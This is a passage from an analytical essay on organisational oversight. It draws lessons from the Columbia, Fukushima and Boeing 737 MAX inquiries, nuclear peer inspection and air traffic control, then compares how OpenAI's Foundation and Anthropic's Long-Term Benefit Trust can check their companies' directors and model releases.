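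Both studies relied heavily on what members said about their own organisations. Members know better than anyone whether they feel able to object at a meeting, but they may describe a cooperative they love too favourably. Neither study shows that members who regain control from managers become more responsive to outsiders.

### Mechanisms and frequency

A single case can disprove a claim that something must always happen. John Lewis disproves the claim that a staff-owned company in serious financial trouble has to sell shares to outsiders, and the British and Brazilian cooperatives contradict the claim that degeneration is inevitable. A detailed case can also reveal a mechanism that a theory has missed. At Ben & Jerry's, for example, outsiders could punish the parent company but not the independent directors who had made the decision.

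These cases cannot show how common their outcomes are, because people chose them for being famous, successful or troubled. Suppose 100 companies had mission guardians and ten of them had a public conflict. If journalists covered all ten but only five of the other 90, readers would hear of 15 companies and might conclude that two-thirds of guardian arrangements lead to public conflict, when the true rate would be 10%.

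Ben & Jerry's would have looked like a quiet success to anyone who studied it in 2019. Mondragon attracts attention because of its size. The British cooperatives were all still trading when the research began, so none of them could be a group whose open rules had led to collapse.

To estimate frequency, a researcher would need to follow every such organisation from the start, as Burdín did with new firms in Uruguay. This is barely possible yet for mission guardians, because Fried and Reiter found only three companies that gave guardians power over investors while pursuing a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests.

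## What inquiries into nuclear, space and aviation failures found

The decisions at Mondragon, John Lewis and Ben & Jerry's mainly put money and jobs at risk. When a decision kills people, governments often appoint an inquiry that can read internal emails and question the staff involved. Inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Fukushima nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes all found that insiders had overruled, weakened or avoided a check that might have prevented the disaster.

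The three organisations were not wholly insular, because outsiders could remove their leaders. The American president appoints the head of NASA, the space agency, and shareholders elected the boards of Boeing and TEPCO, the power company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. But these outsiders, and the regulators who supervised the two companies, relied heavily on insiders to tell them what was dangerous.

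### Columbia and the cancelled request for images

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air came through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

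Engineers noticed the strike on launch film the next day, 17 January, but the film was not clear enough to show the damage. The American military could photograph a spacecraft in orbit, and staff asked for its help by three routes:

- Bob Page, from the group that reviewed launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on 17 January.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called the NASA manager Lambert Austin on 21 January, because some of his staff were analysing the strike and wanted images.
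- Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team doing that analysis, emailed his own engineering department the same day and asked it to "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, and on 22 January the military began planning how to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the request cancelled within 90 minutes of NASA making it.

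Ham had asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they all said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. They heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but to do that they had to know how bad the damage was, and they needed the images to find out. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

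NASA's separate safety staff did not intervene either. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for images and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. Those managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough to help, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

Managers had also become used to foam loss. In October 2002, a piece of foam hit one of the shuttle's boosters, and at the review before the next flight, officials classified foam loss as an "accepted risk". Part of the argument for flying was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. This was weak evidence of safety, since even with a 1% risk of such damage on every flight, there would have been about a one in three chance of seeing none in 112 flights.

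During Columbia's flight, Ham wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". But reopening the question would have forced NASA to delay the next shuttle flight, due in about a month, and perhaps part of the International Space Station. Many of the people who would have had to reopen it had taken part in the review that settled it. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people in this position mostly defend what they have already decided.

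The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that managers asked the right technical question, whether the foam had hit hard enough to cause a burn-through. They failed to get the evidence to answer it. According to one person's notes, Ham said there was no point in looking because NASA could not repair any damage. The board later concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had recognised the damage within the first week.

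The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. Its executive summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, called for this body to have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority at every level. Managers who had to meet a launch date would then need to persuade someone who was not responsible for the schedule. The new authority would still be part of NASA, so the remedy separated two groups of insiders, much like the separate boards that Hansmann and Thomsen studied at Danish foundations.

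### Fukushima and its regulator

The regulator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was outside the company and had legal power over it, but did not use that power effectively. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's electricity supply. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission of ten people to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, including a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In July 2012 it blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" (quoted in beSpacific's *Report*). It traced the root causes to the organisational and regulatory system rather than to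 any individual's incompetence.

The commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The English summary, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, gives several examples. TEPCO and the agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, but gave it no specific instructions.

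A government safety commission told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of electricity. It then asked the companies to write the report explaining why, so the government would be using the companies' own reasoning to justify regulating them lightly.

The regulator was easier to capture because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a strict decision could set back the ministry's own policy. It also lacked expertise and let companies apply some rules voluntarily. An outside forum with legal powers can therefore fail for much the same reason as a lay board, since both rely on information from the people they are supposed to judge.

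The commission proposed closer monitoring of power companies, a review of the nuclear laws and more use of independent investigations, as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reports. The commission also described what a new regulator should look like. Japan replaced its existing nuclear regulator in September 2012.

Regulatory capture cannot fully explain the Fukushima accident, because the same agency regulated the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it several metres higher above the sea than TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014, Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati attributed the difference to Tohoku Electric's stronger safety culture, and especially to an executive who had insisted on the extra height.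 Because the regulator was captured, safety at each plant depended on the judgement of the company insiders in charge.

### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The American system for approving aircraft deliberately relies on insiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new model, and every aircraft then needs a certificate confirming that it matches that design and is safe to fly. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, engineers prepare evidence that a design meets a rule, and other employees, also paid by Boeing, check the evidence on the FAA's behalf.

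The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

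A committee of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020, lists four instances in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to serve the FAA's interests. It also found that four representatives knew about an alarming simulator test. The table shows what the representatives knew and what they told the FAA:

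| Year | What representatives knew or did | What they told the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four who knew about it told the FAA |
| 2013 | One agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", which Boeing feared would mean higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
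| 2016 | One raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Nothing |
| 2017–2018 | One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor alert that did not work | Nothing |

The simulator result undermined a basic safety assumption in federal guidance, that pilots would react within four seconds. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the committee accepted that some of the other omissions broke no rules either. In Bovens's terms, Boeing had no obligation to explain itself on the matters where the FAA most needed an explanation.

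The representative who spoke up in 2016 had identified the main problems behind both crashes more than two years before the first one. A company of Boeing's size will often have someone inside who recognises a danger, but this warning never reached anybody with independent power to act on it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

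The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787, so delegating less work to industry would not necessarily have solved the problem. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

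Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its harsher judgements may call for some caution. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations themselves were flawed.

#### The expert panel of 2024

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of delegation. The review panel included staff from NASA and the FAA and representatives of unions for pilots, engineers and machinists. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held more than 250 interviews. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

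More than 1,000 people at Boeing worked on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them into a separate part of the company, and the panel thought this had made interference and retaliation less likely. But Boeing could still retaliate through their pay or the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers kept reporting to their old supervisors after the organisation chart changed. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, could also take part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA.

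Other employees had similar reasons to stay quiet. A manager who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate a safety report from someone in his own reporting chain. Staff distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting system and preferred to tell their managers informally. The panel could not confirm that anyone tracked those informal reports systematically. Boeing's senior executives had only a small direct financial reason to care about these problems, since product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

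FAA staff told the panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. The House committee had described much the same fault four years earlier.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms had worked, but Boeing supplied none, so the panel could not determine how much the reforms had achieved. The FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

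#### Delegation in 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing kept some delegated authority, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed its general authorisation for three years. Later that year the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, but only in alternate weeks, as AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* describes. FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks.

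In February 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that Boeing needed to do more work before it could take back full responsibility, according to Lee (2026). In July, the FAA restored Boeing's power to clear 737 and 787 jets, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). The FAA had compared Boeing's results with its own over eight months and found them similar, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

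The comparison was a real test, but Boeing knew about it, so its staff may have been more careful than usual. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time finding problems earlier in production. This is plausible, because a check on a finished aircraft may come too late to reveal poor work inside it.

However, the restored power covers whether each aircraft matches its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so even a perfect inspection of the aircraft that crashed would have passed the software. The FAA's comparison therefore does little to show whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design choice.

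### Peer inspection at American nuclear plants

American nuclear companies built a more successful insider check after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund and govern themselves.

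The institute sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who spend around two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews work. They compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the legal minimum. They present their criticisms to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the institute grades the plant. The grades affect insurance costs, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's.

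These inspectors come from elsewhere in the industry, so they know enough to challenge a reactor engineer's judgement. The Japanese regulator often lacked that knowledge. The inspectors also have a reason to be strict, because a badly run plant threatens their own employers. But the institute does not publish its reports, so people who live near a plant cannot read them.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the system with improving safety, largely because executives did not want to look bad in front of their peers. But he found that peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made few improvements. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent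 the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the chairman and president both left in 1988.

Rees concluded that the institute depended on the public regulator. The institute could not close a plant, but companies took its advice more seriously because they knew the regulator could. Similarly, in the Gujarat experiment, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly where plants feared serious penalties.

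Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much less common over the next two decades. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the institute, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every company with a nuclear plant joined the institute, so there were no similar plants without peer inspection to compare against.

### Staff and outsiders in air traffic control

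Two safety-critical organisations in air traffic control, NATS and Nav Canada, give staff a formal share of power but not control. NATS directs aircraft in British airspace. The government owned all of NATS until 2001, when it sold a large stake to a group of airlines and gave 5% to staff. Nav Canada, a private non-profit company with no shareholders, bought Canada's air traffic control system from the government in 1996.

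| | NATS | Nav Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or board seats | Government 49%, Airline Group 42%, staff 5%, Heathrow's owner 4% | 15 directors: four from airlines, three from government, two from unions, one from business and private aviation, four independents and the chief executive |
| Safety regulator | Civil Aviation Authority | Transport Canada |
| Outside check on charges | Civil Aviation Authority | Airlines can appeal to the Canadian Transportation Agency |
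| Collisions between airliners under its control | None since 2001 | None since 1996 |

Staff have limited power in both cases. NATS employees have a financial interest in the company, but their 5% stake is far too small to decide a vote. Union nominees hold only two of Nav Canada's 15 board seats. Airlines, which use and pay for the service, have four, more than the government or the unions. Passengers have none, although the government's directors may speak up for them.

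The lack of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence, because collisions between airliners were already extremely rare. A better measure is how often aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, examined five air traffic organisations that had moved to a commercial model, including these two. It found safety had stayed the same or improved at all five. That finding is more than 20 years old, and it does not isolate the effect of giving staff shares or board seats.

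A safe system can still fail outsiders in other ways. In August 2023 a flight plan that NATS's software could not process shut down both the main system and its backup. Controllers had to handle plans manually and restrict traffic to keep it safe, which disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. The Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent review, so NATS had to answer to people it had not chosen. Nav Canada lost most of its income to the pandemic in 2020 and raised its charges by about 30%. It had no shareholders to absorb the loss, so the airlines paid even though they had four seats on the board.

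Both countries separate the organisation that controls air traffic from the one that regulates its safety. In the United States, the FAA does both. Staff and users can share power in the operating company without weakening the safety regulator, because neither group chooses the regulator's officials.

### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries usually begin with a disaster, so they examine bad decisions far more often than good ones. Suppose managers at an agency overrule 400 safety concerns raised by engineers, and 399 of those decisions turn out to be harmless but one leads to a fatal accident. An inquiry will study the fatal decision, and the managers will look reckless, but that one case does not show whether they were too dismissive in general. Investigators would need to compare it with the other 399, and few inquiries have the time or records to do so.

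Hindsight makes this problem worse. Rocha's request for images looks urgent to anyone who knows how the flight ended, but his managers received it on the same day as a reassuring message from a colleague. Shuttle managers regarded this colleague as an expert on the heat shield, although his expertise was in its tiles and not in the panels where the foam hit. The Columbia board warned that investigations too often blame the last step in a complex process, so it also examined NASA's history and budget. However, a wider search also gives investigators more chances to find the causes they expected.

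Different investigators can draw different lessons from the same disaster. The International House of Japan (2026) notes that several bodies examined Fukushima, each with its own perspective and proposals. Readers can have more confidence in findings on which the inquiries agree, although many of them relied on the same witnesses.

These inquiries are also an indirect test of the claim about insular governance, because none of the failed organisations was worker-controlled. NASA is a government agency, and Boeing and TEPCO were companies with outside shareholders. Much of the pressure on them also came from outside. Boeing was trying to compete with a new Airbus model, and senior managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. NASA was under pressure to finish the space station. Both cases give some support to the rival claim that outside pressure can push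 an organisation away from safety.

The employees who recognised the danger at NASA and Boeing had little power to act on it. Giving staff a vote might have made it easier for them to speak up, or a majority might have voted to keep to the schedule that protected their jobs. The second possibility should be taken seriously because the plywood cooperatives had no better safety record than conventional mills, even though the cooperatives' members worked beside the saws themselves.

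## Who can remove whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a group that is responsible for protecting the company's mission and can replace company directors. This is meant to give someone who recognises a danger power over the people who could act on it. At OpenAI the group is the board of a nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic it is the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both groups choose their own successors. Each group's power over a dangerous decision depends on who else elects directors, who can overrule the group, and how early it learns what the company plans to do.

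### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose directors chose new directors and could vote one another off the board. By 2019 it needed more money than donors were giving, so it set up a partnership that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

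OpenAI added rules that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Formally, the board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without the agreement of anyone who stood to lose money. It dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### The attorneys general's terms

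In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on terms that they published at the time. The most important for the guardians' power are:

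- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.
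- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance profit against its purpose. A director who approved a dangerous release because it would please investors would break a specific rule. The breach would still be hard to prove, because a director can sincerely believe that a profitable model is also safe.

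The overlap between the boards is a greater weakness. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both. Almost all the people with the power to remove the company's directors were therefore company directors themselves. If a Foundation board of eight had only the minimum of two directors who were not on the company's board, the other six, or 75%, would sit on both. In Hansmann and Thomsen's study of Danish foundations, companies did best when the overlap was no more than a quarter.

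The overlap also extends to the committee. In late 2025, all four of its members except Kolter were also directors of the company. They knew the business well, but they might have to judge the release of a product they had supported as company directors. The committee can halt or change a release, but Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore have no record of how the committee has used this power.

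The attorneys general can enforce these terms in court, but they can also agree to change them. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The terms are most likely to come under pressure when the company needs to attract shareholders, because it then has a reason to weaken rules that shareholders dislike.

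### Anthropic's Trust before the listing

After Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, critics questioned how secure its power to elect directors was. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitored AI developers' safety practices, objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate the Trust", and that Anthropic had not published the details.

The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board on 14 April 2026. Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority. The business-ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elected a majority as promised.

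The Trust's majority on the board did not last long. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had still not replaced him in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author who had read the company's charter, describes the board at that point. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, and shareholders had elected an equal number of directors. Common shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

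The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. For about five months, the Trust's directors could therefore lose a vote on a release even if they all opposed it. Dario Amodei probably could not have used this rule to block his own dismissal, but his opponents would still have needed a fourth vote.

The charter also required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This gave the trustees a chance to act through their directors. But the trustees had signed a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published, and loops notes that this agreement might have limited which directors they could choose.

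### The founders' share

Anthropic added a special share for its founders to a later confidential draft of its listing documents, having left it out of the first, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic disclosed the structure on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November.

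The company now has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
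| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Protos) reports that Anthropic warned investors that they could not change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

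Seven founders belong to the company that holds the share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can usually direct the whole 50.1%. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

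The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote independently. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these shares gave each founder about 1.6% of the company's total voting power after the listing. Together that is about 11.2%, so when all seven agree they have roughly 61% of the general vote. Dario Amodei needs the support of only three of the other six founders to control the Class F share.

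The founders' control of Anthropic ends through departures rather than on a fixed date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process therefore takes at least 540 days, or almost 18 months. With three founders left, it would not start, and two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

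Ordinary Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose, and the Trust would keep its seats as long as the Class T share remained. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. New shareholders could therefore need several annual elections to replace all the directors they could elect. Even someone who bought every Class A share could not take over the board while the Trust kept its majority.

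### Who can override or end the Trust

Press reports before the filing said that holders of 85% of the shareholders' votes could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The pre-listing charter did not grant this power. According to loops, it allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. He inferred that any way for shareholders to end the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

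The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the Trust. Employees would vote with Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. These shares expire when the founders' share does. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic says only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters".

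Thezvi's account is plausible, because there would be little reason to give employees a class of voting shares that could not affect anything important. Libnanews also reports that the Class T arrangement has its own rules for amendment. But neither account states the majority needed, or whether founders and employees can abolish the Trust, change its powers or only reverse particular decisions. Anyone relying on thezvi's conclusion would need to check it against the prospectus's section on capital stock, which sets out the rights of each class.

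The founders' 50.1% matters even if the old threshold still applies. If changing the Trust took 85% of the general vote, outside investors would have lost any power to change or end it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The founders, with 61%, would need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the votes held by everyone else.

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because investors had the power to remove its guardians, but they wrote before the listing documents appeared. If thezvi is right that founders and employees have taken over that power, the check on the guardians is now mostly inside the company. Founders and employees may still correct guardians who make a serious mistake, but the guardians would no longer be accountable to investors.

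The Trust's control over its majority is also limited. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article on the final prospectus, that one of the Trust's four appointments needs additional approval. Thezvi also notes that one seat works differently. Without that approval, the Trust could fill only three of the seven seats, less than a majority.

Outsiders have no formal say over who becomes a trustee. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, which gives Daniela Amodei, a founder who sits on that committee, a chance to object but not a veto.

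Most companies listed on Nasdaq must have an independent nominating committee, one of the usual protections for shareholders. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which it created to protect the public, has the power to elect a majority of directors. That makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

### A disputed release

The structures are easier to compare in a particular dispute. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model in two weeks, and the guardians think it is too dangerous. These are the main powers available:

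| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The company's board |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Replace the company's directors | The Foundation, for every seat | The Trust for four seats, and shareholders for three |
| Choose new guardians | The Foundation's directors | The trustees |
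| Overrule the guardians | No vote for investors | Founders and employees together, according to thezvi |

At OpenAI, the safety committee can order the company to stop without the approval of the company's board. Altman could try to persuade the committee's members, or ask the Foundation's board to appoint different ones. If he released the model anyway, the company's board could dismiss him. If that board supported him, the Foundation could replace its directors, but those same directors would cast most of the Foundation's votes.

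The attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation failed to enforce the terms, but they would first have to learn about the dispute, and two weeks is very little time to investigate and persuade a judge. They could more easily act against a planned change to the committee's powers, because OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance. Investors could not replace the Foundation's directors, and if they sued over lost profits, the defendants could cite the rule that directors must ignore profits when deciding on safety.

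Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent power to halt a release. The company says in its S-1 that the trustees do not manage its daily business or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either. They could advise the board and ask the directors they elected to oppose the release. If all four of those directors' seats were filled and the four agreed, they could outvote the other three directors, stop the release and dismiss Amodei if he disobeyed.

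The directors might side with Amodei instead, since the Trust elects them but does not direct their votes. The trustees would then have to remove them and find replacements, which could be slow, as the Trust had left Kreps's seat empty for about five months. If two of the Trust's four directors opposed the release and two supported it, removing the two supporters without replacing them would leave the two opponents outnumbered by the three directors elected by the founders.

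If thezvi's reading is correct, Amodei could try to overrule the Trust by winning over three other founders and enough employees. He might fail, since the founders and staff may share the trustees' concerns. But the people deciding would be those who build the model and own shares in the company, and the public would have no say.

Anthropic's public shareholders could not vote the release down, but some of them could sue. Delaware law lets shareholders challenge how a public benefit corporation balances its duties only if they own enough shares, usually at least 2% of the company. At the $1.5tn valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, a 2% stake would have cost about $30bn. For a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. The listing therefore gave many more outsiders a way to sue, but they, including people whom the release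 might harm, gain this right only if they can afford to buy the shares.

Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company, but OpenAI's guardians can act faster, which matters most when the danger is immediate. A trustee who can replace the board next month has little influence over a release next week, unless directors change their decision because they expect to lose their seats.

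If the guardians wrongly held back a safe and valuable model, OpenAI's investors could not vote to overrule them. Anthropic's founders and employees might be able to overrule them, and would have the technical knowledge to recognise the mistake. But the same power would let them remove guardians who were right, so its value depends on whether they or the guardians are more likely to be mistaken.

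### What outsiders can find out

Both companies' guardians and outside forums need information before they can use their powers. Kolter has the right to attend company board meetings, which gives OpenAI's guardians one source of information beyond what managers choose to send the committee. He would still see mainly what managers had prepared for the board, so a right to question staff directly might help more.

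Anthropic had to disclose much more when it prepared to sell shares. Its S-1 showed publicly for the first time how the founders would share control and when that control would end. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, also reviews such documents before investors can buy. A lawyer who compared the drafts in Legal 500 found that Anthropic had removed a claim to have achieved the fastest business adoption of any technology in history and replaced some projected revenue figures with past results. The lawyer inferred that the regulator had asked for these changes, although its comments were not yet public.

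This makes Anthropic accountable to a body that can delay a sale of shares worth billions of dollars, but only for the accuracy of the information it gives investors. An official can ask Anthropic to support a claim about revenue growth, but has no power to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### The case for insulation

Companies that go public usually give shareholders more influence. Anthropic argued that its seven co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that investors might otherwise push for short-term profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports from the prospectus that the voting arrangements also make an unwelcome takeover more difficult. Anthropic has long worried that authoritarian or malicious people could gain control of AI, so resistance to a takeover is part of its safety argument as well as a benefit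 to its managers.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of what a public benefit structure might prevent. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he imagines that Twitter's directors didn't trust Musk with a public forum. Gadinis thinks they would still have had a legal duty to accept Musk's offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public. The example illustrates the amoral-drift argument and shows why a public benefit charter may matter even if outsiders can't enforce it.

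The charter permits the directors to refuse such an offer but does not require them to, so shareholders who want the money can elect directors who will accept it. The Trust's seats and the founders' share prevent this at Anthropic. Investors in the wider market have tended to prefer boards that shareholders can replace easily. The Standard notes that most large American companies have moved to electing all their directors every year, which makes them respond more quickly to shareholders.

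Removing suppliers' votes reduces their power over Anthropic but does not end it. Amazon and Google together held about 28% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, but their Class N shares gave them no general vote. This answers an early worry that large investors might join forces to abolish the Trust. Their contracts still give them influence. Google, for example, had promised up to another $10bn of financing, subject to conditions. Zinner finds no evidence that a supplier has used such contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but the suppliers Anthropic depends on are superstakeholders.

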